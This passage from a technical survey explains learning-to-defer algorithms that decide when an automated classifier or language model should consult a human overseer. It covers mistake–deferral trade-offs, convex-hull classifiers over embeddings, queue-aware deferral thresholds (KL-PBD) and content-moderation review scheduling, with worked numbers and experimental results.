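mistakes on average in the second. With T = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, taking γ = 1/2,000 gives at least 183 mistakes. With K = 100 and γ = 1/200, it gives about 1,840. Reducing the unnecessary deferrals to a tenth thus multiplies the unavoidable mistakes by ten. For comparison, the explorer with these two rules and p = 0.1% makes at most 1,000 excess deferrals and 999 mistakes on average.

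Both streams consist of independent messages, so the frontier applies even without an opponent, but it depends on the learner getting no feedback after it answers. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), one rule is always right and the learner sees the label when it makes a mistake. An opponent inserts cases into a random stream whose distribution the learner knows. The learner can then keep its mistakes to the order of log T while deferring on at most two ordinary cases on average. Deferrals on inserted cases don't count. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) removes the need to know the distribution and again finds a trade-off between mistakes and deferrals. Its guarantees extend to a learner that sees labels only when it answers, which is the opposite of selective feedback.

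### Long lists of rules

The explorer's limit on mistakes is proportional to N, and the number of mistakes it makes can in fact grow in proportion to N. Suppose the messages come in ten types, and each rule defers the types up to some number and allows the rest. The opponent sends a long run of harmful messages of type 1, then of type 2, and so on. In each run, exactly one surviving rule would allow the messages, so the filter keeps allowing them until a review removes that rule. The filter makes about 1/p mistakes per run, and what it learns in one run doesn't prevent mistakes in the next. It is an open question whether a different algorithm could avoid the factor N while keeping the √T rate.

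For random cases, Gangrade and colleagues give bounds that depend on N only through its logarithm. Their second algorithm picks a surviving rule at random, favouring rules that have deferred less, and follows that rule, except that with probability p it sends the case for review regardless. On average, it makes at most 8 ln T ln(NT)/p mistakes and pT + ln(N)/p excess deferrals.

Random data help because rules with similar error rates drop out at about the same time. Rules that err on 10% of cases all last for roughly ten times as many cases as rules that err on every case, but following one of them causes a tenth as many mistakes per case. Each group of rules with similar error rates therefore causes about the same number of mistakes, however many rules it contains, and only about log T groups matter. For a million cases, this bound is lower than the simple average of (N − 1)/p only when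 the list has at least a few thousand rules.

When an adaptive opponent can spread the errors of different rules over different times, the known ways to avoid the factor N have drawbacks. The bounds for the weighted algorithm that combines the two scores grow only logarithmically with N, but they grow with T at the slower T^(2/3) rate. With a penalty of λ for each deferral and a benchmark that defers A times, the algorithm makes on average at most 2 ln(N)/p + 2λA/p mistakes and at most pT + 2 ln(N)/λ excess deferrals. For a billion rules, a million cases and A = 100,000, setting p = 5% and λ = 0.001 gives limits of about 4,800 mistakes and 91,000 excess deferrals. The explorer's guarantee would be useless with so many rules. A refined version of the weighted algorithm gets close to √T on both scores when the benchmark itself defers only about √T times, even if this isn't known in advance.

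When there are few distinct kinds of case, the explorer's limit improves, because the number of kinds can replace N in it. After one review of a case of a given kind, the only rules left are those that defer that kind or give it the observed label. If a later review of the same kind shows a different label, only rules that defer that kind remain. With ten kinds of case and two labels, the limit can therefore use ten instead of 59,049, the number of possible rules.

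### When only constant deferral is free of mistakes

A benchmark always exists because one of the rules defers everything. If every other rule makes at least one mistake on the stream, the rule that defers everything is the benchmark, and excess deferrals can't be positive. A filter that sends every message to the overseer then has no mistakes and no excess deferrals, even though it automates nothing.

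The explorer moves towards the same outcome. Suppose the only rule that answers is wrong once in 1,000 messages, which many operators would accept. With p = 0.32%, the filter removes it after about 316 errors on average, or around message 316,000, and then defers every message to the overseer. The theorem still holds in this case. A rule that makes only ten errors in a million messages has about a 97% chance of remaining after all of them, so the filter can continue to use it.

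This also explains why the √T result doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) rate in the base game. With no visible features and a mix of labels, allowing everything and blocking everything both lead to mistakes. The benchmark of Gangrade and colleagues then always defers, so competing with it no longer requires the filter to find the better answer.

### Experiments with imperfect rules

Their experiments have this problem because all 600 rules they tested made mistakes, so they relaxed the second algorithm. After n labels, it removes a rule only if the rule has made more than εn + √(2εn) observed mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and 200 labels, a rule can make four observed mistakes without being removed. The algorithm ignores a label if every surviving rule was wrong, and it also learns when the chosen rule itself defers. The benchmark becomes the rule with the fewest mistakes, with ties broken by fewest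 deferrals.

One task used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which the underlying model was about 90% accurate. Deferring revealed the true class. The other task was to identify six gases from chemical sensor readings taken over 36 months. The learner saw data from eight sensors, and deferring returned the prediction of a model that used all sixteen. The learner was therefore trying to match that model, which was only about 87% accurate, rather than identify the true gas. Gangrade and colleagues give the accuracy with eight sensors as about 77% in the main text and 67% in the appendix.

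In runs of up to 4,000 cases, averaged over 100 repetitions, excess deferrals were negative or close to zero. They appeared to grow as √T when the learner was compared with a stricter benchmark, the rule that deferred least among those with no more mistakes than the learner. In shorter runs of 500 cases, with 200 combinations of p and ε, the results came close to those of the best fixed rules chosen afterwards with every label available. Across these combinations, the learner made at most about 50 mistakes on the photographs and 120 on the gases.

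These results are encouraging for the method but don't test the theorems. With 4,000 cases, 600 rules and p near 1.6%, the proven limits on mistakes exceed the number of cases. The cases also arrived in random order, which is easier than an order chosen by an adaptive opponent. Gangrade and colleagues leave the analysis of the relaxed algorithm to future work.

An operator would also have to choose p and ε before seeing the data. A larger ε generally led to more mistakes and fewer deferrals. The effects of changing p were less regular, and the best p depended on ε. Gangrade and colleagues leave open how to set the two during operation. They call purely random review "somewhat unsatisfying" because a case that resembles hundreds of reviewed ones is as likely to be reviewed as a completely new one.

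## Using the similarity of cases to ask less often

A system can often skip a consultation when a new case resembles cases that the overseer has already decided. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of consultations can grow as slowly as ln T, where T is the number of cases, if cases arrive at random and each correct answer covers a simple region in a space where similar cases are close together. In the paper's simplest setting, about 55 consultations are enough for a million cases, and the system makes no mistakes. This benefit shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and current text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

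### Queries as points in space

The main example is a service that answers users' questions. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers, so that similar questions lie close together in d-dimensional space. For each question, the system either guesses one of N possible answers, or labels, or consults the overseer. Feedback is selective, as in the base game.

The reward is β for a correct guess, α for a consultation and γ for a wrong guess, where β is at least 0, α is at most 0 and γ is no higher than α. The benchmark has access to every label, so it receives β each time. A consultation therefore adds β − α to the regret, and a wrong guess adds β − γ. In the experiments, the rewards are 1, −1 and −10, so a consultation adds 2 and a wrong guess adds 11. With the loss from an error scaled to 1, this corresponds to a loss of about 0.18 per deferral. Every consultation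 counts towards regret because this benchmark never defers, whereas the benchmark of Gangrade and colleagues could.

The main assumption is that each label's region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This holds, for example, if each label has one typical question and the correct label for any question is that of the nearest typical question.

### Answering only inside the hull

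The Conservative Hull-based Classifier works as follows.

1. It stores every question that the overseer has labelled, grouped by label.
2. For a new question, it checks whether the point lies in the convex hull of one group, the smallest convex region that contains all the group's points.
3. If so, it answers with that group's label.
4. Otherwise, it consults the overseer and adds the question to the correct group.

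On a line, the hull of a group is the interval from its lowest point to its highest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. To tell whether a new point is in the hull, the system only has to check whether it is a weighted average of the stored points, which standard optimisation software can do efficiently. This avoids constructing the hull itself, which would take too long in many dimensions.

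The classifier never errs if the assumptions hold. All the stored points with a given label lie in that label's region. Since the region is convex, it also contains their convex hull, so any question inside the hull has the same label, whatever order the questions arrive in. The reasoning resembles eliminating rules from a finite class, except that here there are infinitely many ways to divide the space.

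If a region isn't convex, the classifier's mistakes can go undetected. Suppose a shop is closed before 9:00 and after 17:00, and the first two labelled examples are "closed" at 8:00 and "closed" at 18:00. Noon lies between them, so the classifier answers "closed" and gets no correction.

Some evidence suggests that the assumption is roughly right. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, found approximately convex regions in networks for text, images, audio and other data. Fine-tuning generally made the regions more convex. But a guarantee of no mistakes requires exactly convex regions and an overseer who is always right.

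### Why a million queries can need only 55 consultations

Suppose each query is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Queries below 0.5 have one label and queries above it have the other.

If n queries have fallen in the lower half, they divide it into n + 1 gaps with the same average length. The hull covers everything except the two outer gaps, so on average it misses a share 2/(n + 1) of the lower half. The classifier hasn't stored all n points, but the hull is the same as if it had, because any point it answered by itself was already inside.

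By round t, each half has received about t/2 queries, so each hull leaves about 4/t of its half uncovered. The chance of a consultation in round t is therefore about 4/t, which is 4% at the hundredth query and 0.04% at the ten-thousandth. Adding these chances over T rounds gives about 4 ln T consultations, or 28 for a thousand queries, 55 for a million and 83 for a billion.

The base game needed about 10,000 labels from the overseer for a million messages in the worst case, because each label only refined an estimate of a proportion. Here, if two points have the same label, every query that falls between them has that label too, so the classifier consults the overseer only where the label is still in doubt.

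Réveillard and colleagues prove that on a line with N labels, the classifier makes at most 2N ln(T + 1) consultations on average over T queries. The queries don't have to be evenly spread, as long as no single value has a positive probability, because the argument about gaps depends only on the order of the points. With five labels and 5,000 queries, the limit is 85 consultations. In their simulation with evenly spread queries, the average regret was 142, which corresponds to 71 consultations.

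The number of consultations could be lower still. In the example with two labels, a query below every stored point of the lower label must also have that label, because otherwise the upper label's region would have a gap in it. Once both labels have appeared, this deduction removes the consultations at the two ends of the line, which are about half the total. Réveillard and colleagues describe a general version of this deduction but leave it out of their analysis and experiments.

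When queries lie on a line, no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in loss. Even if the overseer had labelled all the first t queries, a gap of order 1/t would usually remain around the boundary between two labels. When a query falls in that gap, the system must either consult the overseer or risk a wrong guess. The proven lower limit grows at the same rate as the upper one, but its constant is much smaller. For two labels and a million queries, the lower limit is about 0.15 times the loss from one consultation, while the upper limit is 55 times that loss.

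### More dimensions

In d dimensions, the classifier's regret is of order (ln T)ᵈ. If the queries are evenly spread over a cube, the largest term in the bound is

(β − α) × F × (ln T)ᵈ / ((d + 1)ᵈ⁻¹ d!).

F counts each corner of the label regions once for every chain of edges and faces that meet there, which gives 8 for a square and 48 for an ordinary cube. Corners matter because a hull of random points fills the middle of a region quickly but takes much longer to reach the corners. Text embeddings usually lie on the surface of a sphere, where the exponent is d − 1.

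For two labels that each cover half of the space, this term corresponds to about 500 consultations per million queries in two dimensions and 2,600 in three. The figure for twenty dimensions, about 10,000, is misleadingly low because the bound also contains smaller powers of ln T, which can dominate when d is large. Nobody has worked out how the constants on these smaller terms depend on d. The bound is informative only when T is exponentially large in d.

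In simulations, the method quickly stopped helping as the number of dimensions grew. With 5,000 evenly spread queries and five labels, the classifier consulted the overseer about 1,500 times in four dimensions, 4,700 times in ten, and on every query in fifty.

The embeddings in their experiments have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a hull needs at least 785 points to have any volume, and covering much of a region takes exponentially more. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull of the entire dataset. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports the same for test images in a feature space with only 64 dimensions. The conservative classifier's condition is even harder to meet, because the new point has to lie inside the hull of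 a single label.

The classifier also gains little when questions cluster tightly around typical examples. Réveillard and colleagues show that its regret is at least of order (ln T)ᵈ for a wide range of distributions, including highly concentrated ones, because the hull still has to reach the corners.

### Guessing from the centres

When the questions form clusters, the system can learn the clusters' centers instead of their boundaries. The Center-based Classifier first consults the overseer on every question and averages the positions of the questions that share a label. Once every label has enough examples, it stops consulting the overseer permanently and gives each later question the label of the nearest average.

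For horizons up to eᵈ, its regret is at most

8.2(β − α)(ln N + 1)/p + 2(β − γ)(N + 1),

where p is the probability of the rarest label. If all labels are equally common, p is 1/N and the regret is proportional to N ln N. It doesn't grow with T within this range. A million is less than eᵈ once d is 14, so for real embeddings the limit on the horizon hardly matters.

The factor N ln N comes from waiting for rare labels to appear. With 100 equally common labels, it takes about 520 random questions on average for every label to appear. Under the theorem's assumptions, about eight examples of each label are enough to locate its centre. The chance that a later question lies far enough from its label's centre to cause an error is at most about e⁻ᵈ, so eᵈ guesses produce at most about one such error.

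These assumptions require widely separated clusters. The squared distance between any two centres must be at least 80σ²d, where σ measures the scatter of questions around their centre in each direction. For normally distributed questions, the centres must be at least about nine times as far from each other as a typical question is from its own centre. This can be plausible in an unbounded space, where distances between centres can grow with the dimension d, but on a sphere of radius 1 two centres are at most 2 apart. Réveillard and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be unrealistic on the sphere, and suggest that a proof designed for it could use a weaker condition.

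### A threshold for guessing

The Generalized Hull-based Classifier can guess labels for questions outside the hulls. Once every label has at least one example, it measures the distance from a new question to each hull. It guesses the label of the nearest hull if that distance is at most τ times the distance to the second-nearest hull, and otherwise consults the overseer. For example, if the nearest hull is 0.3 away and the second-nearest is 0.5 away, it guesses when τ is at least 0.6.

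Setting τ = 0 gives the conservative classifier, while at τ = 1 the classifier never consults the overseer after the initial phase. Intermediate values reduce consultations but allow some errors. The ratio of distances works like a confidence level, but the classifier compares it to a fixed threshold and doesn't learn how often its guesses are right.

The following table gives the regret in simulations with 5,000 queries in a cube and five labels, using the best threshold for each case. Consulting the overseer every time gives a regret of 10,000.

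| Dimensions | Conservative, evenly spread queries | Generalised, evenly spread queries | Conservative, clustered queries | Generalised, clustered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 110 | 130 | 106 |
| 4 | 2,972 | 1,593 | 2,337 | 573 |
| 10 | 9,489 | 5,233 | 8,821 | 23 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9,559 | 10,000 | 23 |

In fifty dimensions, the generalised classifier has almost no regret on clustered queries but saves very little on evenly spread ones. Clusters become easier to separate as the dimension rises, because the distance between their centres grows while the scatter in each direction stays the same. The centre-based classifier does about as well on the clustered queries, with a regret of 24, but only when it collects far fewer examples than the theoretical number. With the theoretical number, its regret is 205.

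No regret bound exists for the generalised classifier with τ above 0. When it guesses the answer to a query outside its hulls, it doesn't add that query to them, so results on hulls of independent random points no longer apply. Réveillard and colleagues considered one possible proof, but it would only bound the number of errors to the order of T^((d−1)/d). For ten dimensions (d) and a million queries (T), that is about 250,000.

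### Question-answering experiments

For their main experiment, Réveillard and colleagues built a dataset from pairs of Quora questions that annotators had marked as paraphrases or not. They linked the paraphrases into groups and checked a sample by hand, which left 7,365 questions in 1,103 groups. One answer fits all the questions in a group. The system started with one example from each group and then received the other 6,262 questions.

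They compared the generalised classifier with the centre-based one and two other baselines. The first, sequential k-means, always guesses the nearest centre and then moves that centre towards the new question, so it learns from its own unverified guesses. The second, an active perceptron, scores every label and consults the overseer when the top two scores are close. They tested each method with three embedding models: Nomic (110 million parameters), E5 (330 million) and Mistral E5 (7 billion).

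| Method | Regret with Nomic | Regret with E5 | Regret with Mistral E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised classifier, best setting | 1,140 | 1,062 | 836 |
| Sequential k-means | 6,204 | 3,531 | 2,442 |
| Centre-based classifier, best setting | 5,654 | 5,533 | 3,289 |
| Consulting every time | 12,524 | 12,524 | 12,524 |

The generalised classifier also had lower regret than the active perceptron, and the gap widened over time. Its lowest regret was 836, which corresponds to at most 418 consultations or 76 errors on average, out of 6,262 questions. The centre-based classifier did poorly because it had too few questions per group. Depending on its setting, it either never consulted the overseer or always did.

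The best results all depend on choosing τ well. With Mistral E5 and ordinary convex hulls, the regret was 836 at τ = 0.9, but 1,204 at 0.95 and 4,048 at 1. Réveillard and colleagues picked the best threshold after seeing the results, which an operator couldn't do. The best threshold also varied between datasets. It was 0.8 on ComQA, a set of 11,214 factual questions in 4,834 groups, and 0.3 on CQADupStack, where they used 99,785 technical questions in 74,519 groups. The lowest regrets on these datasets were 1,870 and 7,549, both with Nomic. On CQADupStack, the regret per question fell from about a half after 3,000 questions to about a third after 24,000, so the classifier was still improving.

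The free example from each group also makes the results look better than a new service could expect. If the overseer had to provide those 1,103 examples at the usual loss, they would add 2,206 to the regret, more than twice the regret from all later questions. The total would be about 3,040, still only a fifth of the 14,730 for consulting on all 7,365 questions. On CQADupStack, the free examples make up three quarters of the dataset, so a service starting without them would have to consult the overseer on most questions.

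Replacing the distance to each hull with the distance to the nearest stored question made no meaningful difference on the real datasets. In the simulation with four dimensions and evenly spread queries, the same change more than tripled the regret, from 1,593 to 5,396. So hulls help when there are few dimensions, but with real embeddings the saving seems to come from closeness to earlier questions, and the logarithmic bound doesn't explain it.

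### An adversary that searches for the boundary

The logarithmic result also depends on queries arriving at random. Réveillard and colleagues show that an adversary can force regret proportional to T even on a line with two labels. The adversary knows the boundary between the labels and always sends the point that a binary search for it would test next. If the boundary is at 0.7, the queries are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on.

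Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line and the system knows the labels of all earlier queries. The boundary is then equally likely to lie on either side of the new query, so any guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. With the rewards from the experiments, a guess adds 5.5 to the regret on average and a consultation adds 2, so regret grows by at least 2 per query on average. The system can infer each label from the position of the next query, which shows which way the search went, but by then it has already acted.

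After t random queries, the uncertain gap around the boundary has a width of order 1/t, so the next random query is unlikely to land in it, whereas the adversary puts every query there. Gangrade and colleagues could get a rate of √T against an adversary because their list of rules was finite, which limits how long such a search can continue.

The argument holds only if numbers have unlimited precision. If a computer stores each number to 53 binary digits, the search on a line ends after about 53 queries. An embedding with a thousand coordinates provides a much larger space to search.

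Against this adversary, the conservative classifier consults the overseer every time but still makes no errors. The generalised classifier can do worse if an adversary exploits its guesses. Suppose τ is 0.5, the only labelled points are 0.4 for the first label and 0.8 for the second, and the true boundary is at 0.41. A query at 0.45 belongs to the second label, but it is 0.05 from the first label's point and 0.35 from the second's, so the classifier guesses the first label and repeats this mistake each time the query arrives.

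## Learning when reviews wait in a queue

When reviewers can't keep up, each deferral lengthens the wait for later cases, and the system gets a label only when a reviewer reaches the case. Saketos and colleagues show that the best rule is then to defer when the model's accuracy is below a threshold that falls as the queue grows. A system that starts without knowing the accuracies can come close to this rule, with regret that grows as ln T if every accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, and at most as about √T otherwise.

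When reviews wait in a queue, the system is limited by how fast reviewers work, not only by the total number of reviews. With a cap of 35,000 reviews over 100,000 cases, a system could send all of the first 35,000 cases for review. A team that completes 35 reviews for every 100 cases that arrive would then fall far behind. Reviewers also can't save idle time for a busier period.

### The cost of joining the queue

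The system of Saketos and colleagues is the one described earlier, in which a language model gives each answer with one of K confidence levels of fixed but unknown accuracy. At most one query arrives per round. The system sees the confidence level and the length of the queue, and either accepts the answer or defers the query to experts, who are always right. The cost of round t is

c_wait × Bₜ + c_review × Aₜ + c_error × (1 − Aₜ)(1 − Yₜ).

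Here Bₜ is the number of queries waiting at the start of round t. Aₜ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it accepts, and Yₜ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term adds a cost in every round for each query still waiting for an expert. When the queue reaches its maximum length, the system has to accept. Queries still waiting after the last round add their remaining waiting cost to the total.

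Accepting an answer has an expected cost of c_error × (1 − accuracy). Deferring costs c_review plus the expected increase in future costs from having one more query in the queue. If M is the sum of these two amounts, the best rule is to defer when

accuracy < 1 − M/c_error.

Saketos and colleagues prove that M never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold never rises. The system can calculate M by working backwards from the last round, given how often each confidence level occurs and how fast the experts work. It can estimate both without deferring more often, because it observes the confidence level of every query and the number of queries the experts can handle in each round.

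The calculation is simplest in the last round, when a new query can't delay any later ones. In the paper's main experiments, the loss is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finish one review per round with probability 0.35. A query with b others ahead of it then waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average.

| Queries already waiting | Average wait in rounds | Cost of deferring (M) | Defer if accuracy is below |
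|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

If the experts could always answer at once, the threshold would be 75%. With seven queries waiting, the system should accept even an answer that is probably wrong. The 69% in the first row is also the highest threshold the best rule uses with these settings, because in earlier rounds a deferred query can delay others that arrive after it, which adds to M. An answer that is right 70% of the time is therefore never worth deferring here, even when no queries are waiting.

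This rule minimises the total cost, so it lets more errors through during a busy period. An operator who must keep errors below a fixed limit can't allow that, and may not have enough reviewers to meet the limit. If the limit requires 50 reviews per 100 cases and the team completes 35, the queue grows by 15 with every 100 cases. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies this problem for a model whose reliability drifts. It identifies combinations of arrival rate and drift beyond which no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. When arrival rate and drift are within those bounds, one of its policies handles the extra risk by letting the queue grow while the model is drifting. This works only if the drift ends or the model improves before the queue becomes too long.

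### Acting on a lower estimate

KL-PBD, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, acts on a cautious estimate of each accuracy, so a lucky first review doesn't end its deferrals, as can happen in a greedy system. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and PBD for pessimistic Bellman deferral, after the Bellman equations used to work backwards from the last round.

1. It starts with an estimated accuracy of 0 for every confidence level.
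2. At the start of each round, it adds the labels from newly completed reviews and updates the average accuracy ĥ for each level.
3. For a level with n labels, it lowers the estimate to the smallest accuracy q that satisfies n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T. Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities ĥ and q.
4. It calculates the best threshold for the current round and queue length as if these lower estimates were the true accuracies.
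5. It defers the query if the lower estimate for its level is below that threshold.

For 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side in step 3 is about 14. If the model has been right on all of its first 20 reviewed answers at some level, the lower estimate is only 50%. A lower estimate of 75% requires 49 reviewed answers if all are correct, or about 193 if 90% are correct. By the paper's formulas, the chance that the lower estimate for a given level ever exceeds the true accuracy in 100,000 rounds is less than 0.1%.

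The estimate errs on the low side because only an estimate that is too high can cut off the labels that would correct it. The budgeted algorithm of Reid and colleagues can use an optimistic estimate because it also receives the results of the answers it accepts.

The queue complicates this because a system that underestimates the model at every level also overestimates how much future queries will need the experts. That can raise M and lower the threshold, so KL-PBD may accept some queries that the best rule would defer. Saketos and colleagues show that these errors don't change how fast the regret grows. They trace most of the regret to rounds in which the system defers, and those rounds eventually produce labels. The rest depends on how much the lower estimates move over the whole run, and this total grows only as ln T for each level.

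The delay in the labels does little harm. If the queue holds at most eight deferred queries waiting for labels, the system can make about eight unnecessary deferrals per level before it learns from them, however long each review takes. The waiting time still counts against the system's performance. The argument requires that the experts choose which query to review without any hint of whether its answer is right. If they reviewed suspected errors first, the early labels would make the model look worse than it is.

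### Regret bounds

Saketos and colleagues compare the learner with the best rule for someone who already knows the accuracies. That rule uses the same confidence levels and its reviews wait in the same queue, so regret measures only the loss from having to learn the accuracies.

Let γ be the smallest distance between any level's accuracy and any threshold that the best rule might use, excluding exact ties, where accepting and deferring are equally good. KL-PBD has regret of at most order K ln T/γ. As in ordinary bandit problems, the bound scales with 1/γ rather than 1/γ², because deferring near the threshold is only slightly worse than accepting.

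If some accuracy can be arbitrarily close to a threshold, the regret is still at most √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. This is the √T rate of the accept-or-defer game, with an extra factor of √K because labels at one level give no information about the others. Saketos and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both cases. Any algorithm that does well on every set of accuracies must have at least logarithmic regret, with the factor 1/γ. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than order √(KT), for K up to T, if waiting is penalized or the experts answer at once.

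The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. For 21 equally common levels, 100,000 queries and the costs in the table above, the worst-case theorem limits the regret of KL-PBD to about 22,800. That equals the cost of 91,000 reviews, but the experts can complete only about 35,000. The lower bound for the same settings is less than 0.1, and it would be about 30 if the experts answered immediately. The theorems show how the regret grows, but an operator would need experiments to predict its size.

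These bounds assume that the system is given the frequency of each confidence level and the speed of the experts. Saketos and colleagues also prove that the worst-case guarantee still holds when the system has to learn both. The comparison doesn't count losses from coarse confidence levels, because the benchmark can't separate easy questions from hard ones within a level either.

### When experts answer at once

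If the experts always finish a review before the next round, no queue builds up and the threshold stays at 1 − c_review/c_error. With an error cost of 1 and a review cost of 0.25, that is 75%. If the model is right 90% of the time at some level, the system should accept its answers there, but it first needs enough labels to rule out an accuracy below 75%.

This takes about ln T/kl(0.9, 0.75) reviews, according to the lower bound of Saketos and colleagues. For T = 100,000, that is 11.5/0.0725, or about 159. Each review adds 0.25 to the loss, while accepting adds 0.1 in expectation, so the excess is 0.15 per review and about 24 in total. A system that deferred every query at this level could lose up to 15,000 more than the best rule.

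KL-PBD achieves this bound exactly in the limit of large T. At T = 100,000 the estimate is somewhat low because the algorithm uses ln T + ln ln T instead of ln T. With the larger value, it needs about 193 labels, for an excess cost of about 29.

The same formula shows how the gap matters.

| True accuracy | Reviews needed | Excess cost per review | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
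| 90% | 159 | 0.15 | 24 |
| 80% | 1,650 | 0.05 | 83 |
| 76% | 42,800 | 0.01 | 430 |

In the last row, the system would spend much of the horizon deferring queries it should accept, but this would add little to its total cost. These unnecessary deferrals would matter more to the experts if their time were scarce, so the version with a queue includes waiting costs in the threshold.

Levels with accuracy below 75% don't add to the lower bound, because the system should defer those queries anyway and so gets their labels without extra deferrals.

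### Experiments on mathematical and medical questions

Saketos and colleagues ran their main experiments on two small Qwen language models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The model answered each question 20 times, and the system took the most common answer. The confidence level was the number of answers that matched it. An extra level for cases where the system could extract no answer brought the total to 21.

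The experiments used the costs in the first table, a queue of at most eight queries and 100,000 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs. A query arrived in every round, so the experts could review at most about a third of the queries. The dataset's correct answers served as the experts' labels.

One baseline treats the share of the 20 answers that agree as the probability that the answer is right, so 15 matching answers give a probability of 75%. It uses the best rule for those assumed accuracies and never learns. This works fairly well on the mathematics questions, where answers with more agreement are usually more accurate. The baseline is competitive with KL-PBD there over all 100,000 rounds, because it has no losses from learning and its assumptions are roughly right.

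The baseline's assumptions are badly wrong on the medical questions. Accuracy hardly changes with agreement until all 20 answers agree, and even then the larger model is right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The baseline accepts an answer with 95% agreement and sends answers with low agreement to the experts, although the two kinds are about equally reliable. Its regret on MedMCQA was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD.

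KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, at times only a quarter of KL-PBD's, so KL-PBD seems to be more cautious than it needs to be in practice. Even so, the reported ranges imply that the baseline's regret on MedMCQA was at least five times KL-PBD's. The gap between the baseline and KL-PBD+ also kept growing with the number of queries, as expected for a rule whose assumptions are never corrected.

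Lost feedback again hurt the greedy version, and another method, which adjusts its thresholds gradually, learned too slowly to compete. Saketos and colleagues also tested algorithms that learn the experts' accuracies but ignore the queue. These did about as well as KL-PBD when the experts answered immediately, but generally did much worse with slower experts, because they kept treating the cost of a review as 0.25 when the queue had made it far higher.

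The best rule sometimes defers an answer with more agreement and accepts one with less. This happens when accuracy falls as agreement rises and the threshold lies between the accuracies at the two levels of agreement. A system that only sets a minimum level of agreement can't follow this rule, but KL-PBD can because it learns each level separately.

The conditions favoured learning because Saketos and colleagues drew queries at random from a fixed dataset, which kept the model's accuracy at each level constant. KL-PBD gives old labels the same weight as new ones and can stop deferring at a level once its lower estimate is high enough. If the model later became less accurate at that level, the system would get no labels that revealed the change. Reviews also took equally long at every level, but Saketos and colleagues suggest that questions on which the model is unsure may be harder for experts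 too, in which case the most useful deferrals would take the longest to review.

### Moderation with several kinds of post

In content moderation, a platform also has to decide whether to keep or remove a post while the post waits for review, and it can choose which waiting post the reviewers see next. Lykouris and Weng study a system that jointly decides how to classify each post, whether to send it for review, and in what order reviewers see the waiting posts.

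In the model, each post belongs to one of K types, and the system knows which one. Each post has a cost per period that only a reviewer can see, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The post stays relevant for a limited number of periods, called its lifetime, which depends on its type. In each of these periods, the platform incurs a loss if it shows a harmful post or hides a benign one. A reviewer corrects any wrong decision, but only for the periods that remain, so a review that comes after most of the lifetime has passed is nearly worthless.

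If the platform knows how the costs vary within a type, it can calculate r, the average loss per period from making the better choice without a review. Suppose half the posts of one type cost +1 and half cost −1. Whatever the platform does, it loses 0.5 per period on average, so r is 0.5. If 95% of posts of another type cost +1 and the rest cost −1, the better choice is to remove them all, and r is 0.05.

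Lykouris and Weng contrast this with the common practice of reviewing posts whose average harmfulness is close to the boundary. If posts of one type have a harmfulness of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, their average is on the boundary, but r is 0.05. If posts of another type have a harmfulness of +10 or −4 with equal probability, their average is 3, well into the harmful range, but r is 2, so reviewing one of them does forty times as much good per period.

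Their first algorithm, BACID, assumes that the platform already knows these averages.

1. It keeps a post if the average cost of its type is zero or less, and otherwise removes it.
2. It sends the post for review if β × r × lifetime is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
3. It gives the reviewers a post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, oldest first.

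The second step is a queue-dependent threshold like the one in the first table. An immediate review would avoid a loss of r times the post's lifetime, and the queue length stands for the delay the new post would cause. A larger β lets the queue grow longer, which keeps the reviewers busy when fewer posts arrive but also makes posts wait longer. If L is the longest lifetime, the upper bound on the loss from unused capacity is proportional to 1/β, and the upper bound on the loss from delay is proportional to KβL. Setting β = 1/√(KL) balances the two bounds.

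For example, suppose one post arrives per period, each has a lifetime of 10,000 periods and an r of 1, and the single reviewer finishes a review with probability 0.5 per period. The reviewer can handle only half the posts, so even without delays the platform loses 5,000 per period on the other half. If the platform never uses the reviewer, it loses 10,000 per period. If it sends every post for review, the queue grows until new posts wait for their whole lifetime, and the loss approaches 10,000 per period. BACID stops sending posts when more than 100 are waiting. The average wait is then about 200 periods, and the loss is about 5,100 per period.

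### A benchmark without waiting

Lykouris and Weng compare their algorithms with a plan that has the same review capacity, except that each review takes effect as soon as the post arrives. The plan divides time into windows of at most w periods, and in each window it can send no more posts for review than the reviewers can handle.

The window length w matters when posts and reviewers aren't available at the same time. If posts arrive during the day and reviewers work at night, a benchmark with very short windows can't use the reviewers. A full-day window lets it use the night's reviewers for the day's posts. If the window is as long as the horizon, the benchmark can use reviewers who start work long after a post has stopped being relevant, so it sets a standard that no real system could meet.

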